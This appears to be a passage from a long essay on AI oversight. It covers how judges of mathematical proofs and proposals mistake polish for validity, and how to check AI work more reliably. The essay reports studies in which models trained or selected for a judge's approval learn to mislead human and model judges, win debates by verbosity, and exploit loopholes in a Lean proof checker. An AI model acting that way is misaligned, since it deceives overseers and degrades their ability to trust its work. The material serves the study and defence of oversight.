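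A direct test could use the same mistake in two problems. Crossing out the sixes turns 16/64 into 1/4, which is right, and 36/64 into 3/4, which is wrong. The step is invalid in both. A judge who is asked whether the step is justified and accepts it only in the first problem is judging it by the answer. The comparison has to use invalid solutions because a valid solution to a well-posed problem can't end in a wrong answer, whereas a valid syllogism with a false premise can have a false conclusion.

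### Problems that state the conclusion

When a problem begins "Prove that", the final answer can't help a marker tell valid proofs from invalid ones, because every attempt ends with the same statement, which the marker already knows to be true. A marker who passed any attempt with the right conclusion would pass all of them and have a d′ of 0.

Problems that ask for an answer can often be changed into this form. Dekoninck and colleagues did this with problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by adding the answer to the problem statement so that the solver had to justify it.

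In a proof task, a believable conclusion doesn't help a judge tell valid proofs from invalid ones, but it may still influence the judge. If it makes people readier to accept an argument, it will do so for every proof of a true theorem, including the invalid ones. We can measure this effect with the tidy argument about multiples of 3, because the version about multiples of 4 has the same flaw but a false conclusion. Belief bias predicts that judges will reject the version about 4 more often, and the difference in rejection rates would show how often they accept an invalid proof because its theorem is true.

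## What happens when work is trained or selected to satisfy the judge

A marker who trusts a polished proof is relying on the fact that students' polished proofs tend to be valid. A student who writes out a proof neatly has to go through the argument again, which is a good way to find gaps. Students who understand the material also find it easier to present.

A language model can polish an unsound argument as easily as a sound one. If developers train the model to win a judge's approval, or keep only the attempts a judge rates highest, polished work becomes even more common.

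### When every proof is polished

Suppose half of all proofs are valid, and 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones are polished. Out of 200 proofs, 80 valid ones and 20 invalid ones are polished, so a polished proof has an 80% chance of being valid. If all 200 proofs are polished, that chance falls to 50%, the same as the share of valid proofs overall, so polish no longer helps a reader judge whether a proof is valid.

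A judge who accepts every polished proof used to accept 20% of the invalid ones. The judge now accepts all of them, with the same habits, because every invalid proof has been polished to satisfy the judge.

This judge needn't have been careless at first. If a marker's own check finds no fault in 80% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones, and judging by polish gives the right verdict 80% of the time, the marker will be right most often by ignoring the check, like the referee with a trusted author. After the change, judging by polish is right 50% of the time and judging by the check is right 75% of the time. A marker who learned from years of students' work to trust polish would have been right to do so, but could then do badly on a model's work.

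### Keeping the best-rated attempt

Selection can have the same effect without any training. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, ask a judge to rate the attempts, and keep the highest-rated one. This is an easy way to get better proofs if the ratings follow validity. But if the ratings follow polish, extra attempts make the chosen proof more polished, and its chance of being valid stops rising once the attempts include a polished one.

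Selection by the judge is least reliable on hard problems, because few of the attempts are valid. If one attempt in 20 is valid and polish is linked to validity as before, a polished attempt has a 17% chance of being valid. That is better than the 5% chance for a random attempt, but with enough attempts to choose from, the judge will approve the chosen proof nearly every time. Someone who sees only that proof and its rating can't tell how many failed attempts there were.

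### Training on human approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They used two tasks and two small models that are now far out of date:

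- *Reading.* Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- *Programming.* DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The reading model was trained with rewards from one of two reward models, the first built from verdicts on the same kind of task and the second from general preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for the quick tests people tend to write. The table compares people's verdicts before and after training.

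| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In programming, approval and people's error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to incorrect programs. If people had become more willing to approve programs in general, approval of correct ones would have risen too. People also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

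The trained models' wrong answers had fewer of the flaws that people look for. Arguments for a wrong answer no longer contradicted themselves halfway through, and some cited invented statistics. One program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full test set.

It isn't clear that ordinary training would produce such answers. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reviews the code and reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. After correcting them in one of the experiments, the reviewers found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. The bugs were in the training, so people's verdicts still show that wrong answers can become more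 convincing while the share of right ones stays the same. But the numbers in the table don't reliably show how often this happens. People also judged the answers under time limits, and an expert with an afternoon might have caught most of these errors.

### Training on a model's approval

Most later experiments have used a model judge to provide the reward, which makes them cheaper to run and easier to control. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B answered school word problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou had it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

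Zhou also gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training. The values of d′ in this table come from Zhou's acceptance rates in one of three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% → 91% | 1.41 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 1.43 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.72 → 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 1.18 → 0.47 |
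| One judge from each family, all of which must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.83 → 0.22 |

Cai and colleagues attached plausible explanations to answers, which mainly lowered judges' decision criterion, so they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. With training, discriminability fell, meaning that judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B already accepted 96% of right answers before training, so the trained model could win more approval by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers more acceptable, and it did the second. Its wrong answers also misled judges from other companies, so requiring several judges to agree gave limited protection. Zhou found the same pattern without training, when a judge picked the best of many attempts at programming and competition mathematics.

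Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two other small models against separate judges and gives an example of a wrong answer that passed. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly works out 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model almost five times as large, accepted the answer. The mistake is in the last line of a short and orderly solution, and anyone who redoes the sum will find it.

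Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge's approval rate rose throughout training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined as the judge's verdicts became less reliable. A developer who had only the approval rate, and not the correct answers, couldn't have known when to stop training.

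Kenton and colleagues did better by training a critic to argue against each solution. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and took longer to fall. But the critic also competed for the judge's approval, and in early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words.

Models trained against a judge that reasons before its verdict may only learn to deceive more convincingly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges with and without written reasoning, and reports that models trained against the reasoning judges also earned high scores from a stronger judge. They did so with outputs that deceived model judges in general, including those used in a popular chatbot benchmark.

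Training the judge instead of the writer may not fix this. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) trained a judge on the proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues collected, rewarding it for matching the human verdicts. The judge improved, but the researchers suspect it mostly learned to spot faults of style, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics. If so, a writer who learned to fill those gaps with plausible text could undo much of the improvement.

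### Convincing mistakes in research

Mathematicians who mark models' work describe much the same kind of error. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians. Each mathematician marked the models' solutions to their own problems without knowing which model had written them. In the latest results, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completely solved 49% of the problems.

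The only mistake in a faulty solution was often an extra assumption or a false claim that made the problem much easier. The models usually presented it confidently, for instance by attributing the key step to a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so their agreement looked like confirmation. The models almost never declined to answer, even on open research problems, although users strongly preferred no answer to a convincing but wrong proof. Schmitt and colleagues found no sign that the models knowingly hid their mistakes.

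These observations don't show that training for approval is the cause. As any writer improves, the obvious errors disappear first, and the remaining ones are hard to see. A model trained only on checked answers might make similar mistakes.

In a small comparison reported in *Theorist Toolbox*, the economist Moran Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work in three ways on the same open problem, designing incentives to counter grade inflation. In one, it wrote a proof in a single pass. In another, it worked with a second model that tried to refute its claims. In the third, it ran a larger project in which it had to flag every gap and a reviewer could reject results. The second model's objections overturned three claims, including one that a property held in every case, when it held only on average.

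The single pass produced the cleanest document, but only its writer had checked it. The larger project looked the most ragged because it included a list of what remained unproved. Koren concludes that a reader who takes a clean proof document as a certificate is relying on "the one signal the model is best at faking". The instructions for the single pass had also banned phrases like "clearly" and "it is easy to see", which a wary grader might have used to find weak steps.

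Koren's evidence is limited to one problem and three outputs, as the paper stresses. It also compares how much checking each output had received, not how many errors each contained, so it doesn't show that the cleanest-looking proof was the least valid. The warning rests mainly on the reasoning behind it. A model writes well-formatted mathematics just as easily whether or not anyone has verified it, so readers can't tell from the formatting whether the work has been checked.

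In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025), a number theorist, imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He wouldn't rely on it. Readers of human work judge a paper's reliability by its exposition, how it treats awkward cases and whether its methods are standard. With 100 papers from one source, those signals would be the same in all of them, so readers would have to check every paper to find the faulty one.

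In the terms used here, such a system has a very high rate of validity and no cue validity. Whether it is still useful depends on how many of its results the reader relies on. Someone who needs a single result has good reason to believe a paper that is 99% likely to be right. But if a theorem depends on 100 such papers and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Kontorovich proposes having the system supply proofs that a computer can check line by line.

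### When training improves the work

Approval and validity don't have to come apart. The same experiments included comparison runs that rewarded right answers instead of approval:

- Zhou's model became about 3 percentage points more accurate, and the judge didn't become noticeably more generous.
- The larger of Wang's two models gained 5 points, while the judges' approval had produced no detectable gain. The smaller one didn't clearly improve with either reward.
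- Kenton and colleagues' model reached about 77%, higher than with any of the judges.

Wen and colleagues ran this comparison with people. Rewarding correctness made the answers more accurate and increased people's acceptance of wrong ones much less. In programming, people also became more confident in their verdicts and their confidence was better calibrated, so the work had become easier to judge. In the reading task, the answers improved but the arguments for them stayed unconvincing, because the training hadn't rewarded the arguments.

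A right final answer can still come from a faulty proof, as the solutions by o3 showed. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean avoid that problem because a computer checks every step, but the check has to be sound. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) trained a model to write Lean proofs, and the pass rate rose sharply after about 80 training steps because the model had found loopholes in the checking. After the checker was repaired and training resumed from the same point, the model produced a higher share of valid proofs.

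Imperfect judges can also work well where no such check exists. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions, using judges that marked each answer against a list of specific criteria. Training with one cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced on average 95% of the improvement that training with the best judge did. But three frontier models gave the final scores, and the human check on those scores was small. Two experts reviewed 50 of one model's verdicts and found no errors. If the three models and the cheap judge all give higher scores to a certain style, some of the improvement could be in style rather than quality.

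Making a judge stricter can also help if the model is allowed not to answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), raising the standard for acceptance cut one model's wrong answers to factual questions from 31% to 2%, and another's from 18% to 0.4%, but both models declined to answer more questions. This is usually a good trade for a proof that others will build on.

### What decides the outcome

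One factor is how often the model is wrong. Let a be the share of answers that are right, F the false acceptance rate and H the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Zhou shows that the judge's approval rate exceeds the true success rate by:

approval − a = (1 − a)F − a(1 − H)

The gap between how accurate a model appears and how accurate it is can't exceed 1 − a, where a is its actual accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time can appear up to 80 points better than it is, and one that is right 90% of the time can appear at most 10 points better. When Zhou let the model reason, it was 84% accurate before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

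Stronger models therefore make fewer errors, but those errors aren't necessarily easier to catch. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run. People also give stronger models harder problems, which lowers *a* again.

The judge's discriminability matters as well. Wang trained the same small model against three judges of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Judge | Initial d′ equivalent | Answers accepted | Answers right |
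|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.91 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 1.43 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 1.70 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The d′ column shows how well each judge separated right from wrong answers before training, converted from Wang's own measure by assuming normal distributions. The better a judge separated them, the less its approval diverged from correctness. Even so, by the end of training the largest judge accepted 47% of the model's wrong answers, up from 16% at the start.

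A judge's record on ordinary work is only a rough guide to how reliable it will be once models are trained to satisfy it. Plesner and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the frontier models on a fixed set of medical answers. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement score, about 0.76. Training against Gemma gave one of the best results, while training Qwen3 8B against its own verdicts made it worse. Agreement on a fixed set depends on the cues in those answers, and training changes which cues appear.

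The most important factor is whether a model can earn the reward without doing the work. A final-answer check, a repaired proof checker and a list of specific criteria all make that harder, because polished writing alone won't satisfy them. When the reward is a general verdict on whether a proof looks right, developers need experts to mark fresh samples during training. If the judge's approval rises and the experts' marks don't, the model is getting better at satisfying the judge without writing better proofs.

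## Asking questions that only a validity check can answer

Attribute substitution depends on the target attribute being hard to assess. An *oversight task*, in which a person or model checks an AI system's work and reports a verdict, can therefore reduce substitution by making validity easier to assess. The task should also require an answer that a judge can't produce from cues such as layout alone.

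A judge asked "Is this proof good, from 0 to 7?" has to settle everything at once and can turn any impression into a score.

### Rewriting the question

Take the tidy argument about multiples of 3, the untidy one, and the one with headings, whose two cases leave out 2, 5, 8 and so on. A careful judge would answer four narrower questions like this:

| Question | Tidy | Untidy | With headings |
|---|---|---|---|
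| What does the opening line assume? | n² is a multiple of 3 | n isn't a multiple of 3 | n isn't a multiple of 3 |
| Which numbers do the cases cover? | There are no cases | Every n that isn't a multiple of 3 | 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on |
| Which line is the first that doesn't follow, and why? | Line 2 gives no reason, and the same step with 4 in place of 3 fails for n = 2 | None | The conclusion, because 2 is in neither case |
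| What do the sound lines prove? | If n is a multiple of 3, so is n² | The theorem | The theorem's claim for half of the numbers it needs |

These questions aren't equally useful. A judge can answer the question about the opening line by copying it out, and the tidy argument's opening line is correct. Asking for the first bad line is better, because the judge has to name a place and give a reason, which somebody else can test in a few seconds by trying n = 2. Asking what the sound lines prove shows that the tidy argument proves the converse.

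Asking only for the first error also avoids disputes about later lines, which may follow correctly from a false one. But a judge who has checked nothing can still answer "none" and be right about every valid proof, so the task also needs questions about steps that hold. For example, one could ask where the untidy argument would break if 3 became 4. It would break at the case 4k + 2, which a judge can't work out from the spelling.

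A marking scheme differs from a question that only a validity check can answer, because it lists what earns points and the judge still returns a number. That may be why stricter schemes changed the verdicts on university proofs so little.

### Separate ratings before an overall one

Psychologists have studied a milder version of this idea, in which people rate several aspects of something separately instead of giving one overall rating. Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Robyn Dawes (2006) compared the two methods on presentations at scientific meetings and found that raters agreed with one another more when they rated the aspects separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the ratings are valid, because two raters who both mistake neatness for rigour will also agree.

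Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) recommend a similar procedure for business decisions. The decision-makers choose the important questions in advance, answer each one independently, and put off any overall verdict until they have all the answers. The delay is supposed to stop an early impression from influencing later judgements. For a proof, one person who hasn't seen the theorem could write down what the lines prove, and another could compare that with the theorem.

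Recent figures come from a study of research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals alone, then to discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The table shows how often their preferences matched those of researchers in a different pair, by how confident they said they were:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
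|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effect of discussion with the effect of keeping only the confident judgments. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Among confident judgments, agreement rose by 9 points after discussion, but this is only about one standard error, given 76 comparisons before and 65 after. Asking people how sure they are seems at least as useful here as having them discuss their judgments.

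### Comparing two proofs side by side

In *comparative judgement*, judges repeatedly choose between two pieces of work instead of scoring each one, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. The method rests on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's observation that people compare two things more reliably than they measure one. Most people, for example, are better at telling which of two objects is heavier than at saying what either weighs.

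*Comparative Judgment and Proof* (Davies, 2019) is the closest application to proofs. Students read a short proof and summarised it in 40 words or fewer, and mathematicians then compared the summaries in pairs. The scores were reliable and reflected how well students understood that proof, but they weren't related to broader measures of mathematical performance. The mathematicians most valued summaries that mentioned the method of proof and the key mathematical objects.

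The result doesn't carry over to validity, because an invalid proof can also name the right method, even though a summary that names it probably comes from someone who understood the proof. Weight is also a poor analogy, because one of two objects is normally heavier, whereas both proofs may be invalid, and choosing the better one doesn't reveal that.

Comparison can also change what people focus on. Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand dictionaries, one in perfect condition and the other with a torn cover but many more entries. People who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, while people who saw both offered more for the bigger one. A torn cover is plainly a defect, but the number of entries is hard to judge without another dictionary for comparison.

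Judging proofs side by side could help or hurt. Length and detail are easier to judge by comparison than alone, so they might gain influence at the expense of validity. But a marker who sees the untidy argument beside the one with headings might notice that only one has a case for 3k + 2. An experimenter could test this by giving markers the same proofs singly and in pairs, and checking whether d′ is higher for the pairs.

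Evidence from models gives little reason to expect that comparison improves judgments. On the research proposals, the best model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time when comparing two proposals and 58% when scoring them one at a time. Comparison also introduced order as a cue, and swapping the two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

### Five narrow judges

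*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gave separate questions to separate model judges. Its benchmark, IneqMath, tests models on 200 new olympiad-level problems about inequalities. A much easier problem of the same kind is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 shows that C can't be more than 2, which is the right answer, but it doesn't prove that the inequality holds with C = 2 for all other positive a and b.

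Each judge looks for one thing, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all five. The accuracies are against human labels on a development set, which may flatter the judges if the team adjusted them on it:

| Judge | What it checks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the answer is equivalent to the correct one | 100% |
| Toy case | Whether a general claim rests on particular examples | 91% |
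| Logical gap | Whether a step lacks a reason it needs | 96% |
| Numerical approximation | Whether rounding replaces an exact argument | 96% |
| Numerical computation | Whether the arithmetic is right | 71% |

OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) passed all five judges on 8% of the problems, and o3 did so on about 31%. For one model, adding the four judges of reasoning lowered its measured accuracy by 65.5 points. If the judges were right, most of that model's correct answers came with at least one fault in the reasoning.

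Models answered most of these narrow questions well, which supports splitting the task. Showing that five narrow judges beat one general judge would require both to mark the same solutions. The weakest judge, which checks arithmetic, is also the easiest to replace, because an ordinary program can do the same job.

Narrow judges find only the kinds of fault that somebody has listed. The tidy argument contains no generalisation from examples, no rounding and no algebra errors, so only the logical gap judge could reject it. That judge has to do nearly everything a general marker does, and could make the same substitution.

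### Checking a proof in pieces

A method called pseudo-formalization divides the proof instead of the list of faults. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, describe four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. It also records which modules rely on which others.
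2. The model checks each module separately, taking the modules it relies on as proved.
3. It combines the objections into a verdict, ignoring typos and other trivial faults if the user wants that.
4. It repeats the process several times, and accepts the proof only if every run does.

The record of which modules rely on which can't contain a loop, since a loop would be a circular argument. If the tidy rewritten argument correctly cited the source of line 2, it would have to cite the theorem itself, which would create a loop.

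Writing out the premises also helps with steps that sound almost right. One olympiad solution showed early on that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, and later treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but contains numbers of both signs. The two claims may be pages apart in a long proof, but the judge saw them side by side in the rewritten version.

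The hardest test used proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee AI systems' attempts. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen were flawed, with 24 errors in all. To get credit, a judge had to identify both where an error was and what was wrong. Both methods used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without a reference solution.

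In a single run, the method found 66% of the errors, and asking the model to read the whole proof found 54%, a difference of about three errors out of 24. Almost the same share of objections were correct (77% and 76%), so the method didn't find more errors by objecting to almost everything. With repeated runs, the method found 71% of the errors, while the whole-proof judge hardly improved. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to show how often either approach rejects a correct proof.

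Larger tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave similar results. On 200 competition solutions, both approaches found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the one using modules flagged 28% fewer correct steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, the approach using modules found more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms, though both approaches missed roughly 40% of the errors. In these two tests a judge only had to locate the error, so it may sometimes have picked the right place for the wrong reason.

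It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from splitting the proofs. The model did better on the rewritten competition proofs than on the originals even when it judged each proof in one go, though not as well as when it checked the parts separately. Checking each original step by itself, without rewriting the proof, also worked less well than the full method. Both making the parts small and stating exactly what each one assumes and proves seem to matter.

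### What can go wrong between the pieces

A proof can fail even when every part of it is valid. Lines 3 and 4 of the tidy argument form a valid module, which shows that if n = 3m, then n² is a multiple of 3. A system that checked this module without comparing it with the theorem would accept a correct proof of the converse as a proof of the theorem. For the research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a separate check that the proof established the statement in the problem, and gave the same check to the whole-proof judge.

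The argument with headings fails in another way. Both cases are correct, but the claim that they cover every number is missing. Unless the rewriting model adds that claim as a separate module, a judge has nothing to reject until the conclusion, and may not look for missing cases there.

Rewriting also creates the risk that the model adds a proper reason for line 2, which might lead the judge to approve an argument that the author never gave. The method includes an optional step in which a model compares the two versions and repairs any differences, but that comparison is also a judgment and could be wrong.

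False alarms also add up. If a judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound modules, and its mistakes are independent, a valid proof with 20 modules has only a 67% chance of passing. Requiring several runs to agree that the proof is valid lowers that chance further. The stage that discards trivial objections has to offset this without discarding serious ones.

### Training models to write checkable proofs

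Developers could train models to write proofs that are easy to check, instead of rewriting the proofs afterwards. *Prover-verifier training* pairs a stronger model that writes solutions with a weaker one that checks them, and rewards the writer for correct solutions that the checker can confirm.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school word problems. They rewarded the writer when the checker accepted a correct solution in its helpful role, or a wrong one in its sneaky role. They trained the checker on solutions from both roles. As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

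The helpful writer avoided the problem with training for approval because the researchers knew the right answers and rewarded approval only for those. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in advance. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write directly in separate modules, which would at least remove the risks of rewriting.

### When a program checks every step

A *formal proof* is the most thorough form of this approach. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, this checking requires a computer. Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, has a shared library called Mathlib that contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

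Every Lean proof has to pass the *kernel*, a small program that checks each step. Layout, confident wording and the author's reputation don't affect the result. The tidy argument would fail at line 2 because that line gives no reason.

A person still has to read the formal statement to check that it expresses the intended theorem. In Lean, the theorem about multiples of 3 takes one line, which says that for every n, if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Swapping the two halves gives the converse, and Lean's kernel will accept a correct proof of either.

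Checking that a formal statement says what it appears to say can be harder than it sounds, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. One of his examples looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the example is false, though a reader who judged it by its resemblance to the theorem would accept it.

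In this example the mistake makes the statement impossible to prove, so nobody could be misled for long. A mistake that weakens a statement is more dangerous, because the weaker statement can still be proved. Readers can also come to treat "checked in Lean" as a cue that a paper is correct. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main theorem, but a reader who sees the code beside the paper could easily assume it does.

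Some statements also depend on many definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and understanding the statement it proves requires about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

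That argument is reasonable for one kind of mistake. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list, so entering a group wrongly would leave the real one off the list and make the theorem false. The argument is less reassuring if the definition of "simple group" is too narrow, because there would then be less to prove.

A similar division of labour appears in software. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize one of the proof assistant Isabelle's algorithms, which had no precise specification. They obtained three machine-checked versions without writing any Isabelle code. Instead, they decided what correct output should mean, reviewed drafts and suggested a more general approach.

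### How mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Several very large AI-written proofs appeared in Lean in 2026. Hales reports that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long and took 11 days to produce. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. A few days later, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a Lean proof. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mathematicians working on those equations had begun to use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up for people to read.

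On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. He released no accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is more than any referee could have read.

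The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, using four questions that Buzzard had published the week before. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives more detail of the checks:

| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what the Riemann hypothesis says? | Relied on the statement in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
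| Does the code compile? | Compiled all 175,187 modules without errors; dozens of people reported the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to compare it with the theorem proved |
| Is the proof valid? | Ran several independently written checkers on an exported copy, and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms |

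Only the question about the statement needed human judgment. The experts had an advantage there because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit a proof, and a model trying to satisfy the checkers couldn't have chosen an easier one.

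Using several checkers guards against bugs in the kernel. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. He hadn't seen an agent do this without being asked. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including his own, con-leche, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

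These checks show whether the theorem is true, but not why. Someone who wants to understand the proof will need a written account, and a reader can mistake a fluent account for a faithful one. The same day's news included a more traditional attempt at the hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### Research proposals, which have no such check

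No program can check whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether models could predict which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The 92 test pairs are clear cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and gave them scores out of 5 that differed by at least 2 points. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

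The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other 18 scored no higher than guessing could explain. If all 19 models had guessed on every pair, we would expect the best to score about 60%, so even Fable 5's result could be mostly luck. But its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence against luck.

One of the models' errors looks like attribute substitution. Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal to answer a question, such as how to anticipate a certain kind of attack. The scoring guide told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When both proposals answered the same question, the models still relied on this in 42% of their explanations. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on 18 pairs that is only about three more correct choices.

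Agreement among the researchers doesn't prove that they were judging quality. People who like the same methods or style of proposal will agree with one another whether or not those proposals lead to better research. Somebody can eventually find the bad line in a flawed proof and show it to everyone, but there is no comparable check on the preferences in *TASTE*.

Narrower questions might help here too. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask models about the methodological soundness of 1,099 machine-learning proposals instead of their overall merit, though the labels still come from reviewers' scores. One could go further and ask a judge what result a proposal's experiment would give if the hypothesis were false. If the result would be the same either way, the proposal has a fault that another reader can confirm.

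Models do much better when an experiment can answer the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems with a measurable score and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments with feedback is a different skill from judging a proposal on paper, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other. But they suggest that we could test judges of proposals by carrying out a random sample of the proposals, including some that the judges rejected, and seeing which ones produce results.

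## Hiding cues, prompting doubt and testing the judges

Narrower questions help because they make validity easier to assess. Attribute substitution also requires a cue that comes easily to mind and a judge who fails to correct the first impression. Designers of an oversight task can therefore try to hide the cue or make the judge check more carefully.

Either kind of remedy can raise d′. It can also just make the judge stricter, which raising the pass mark would do with no extra work.

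### Hiding the author

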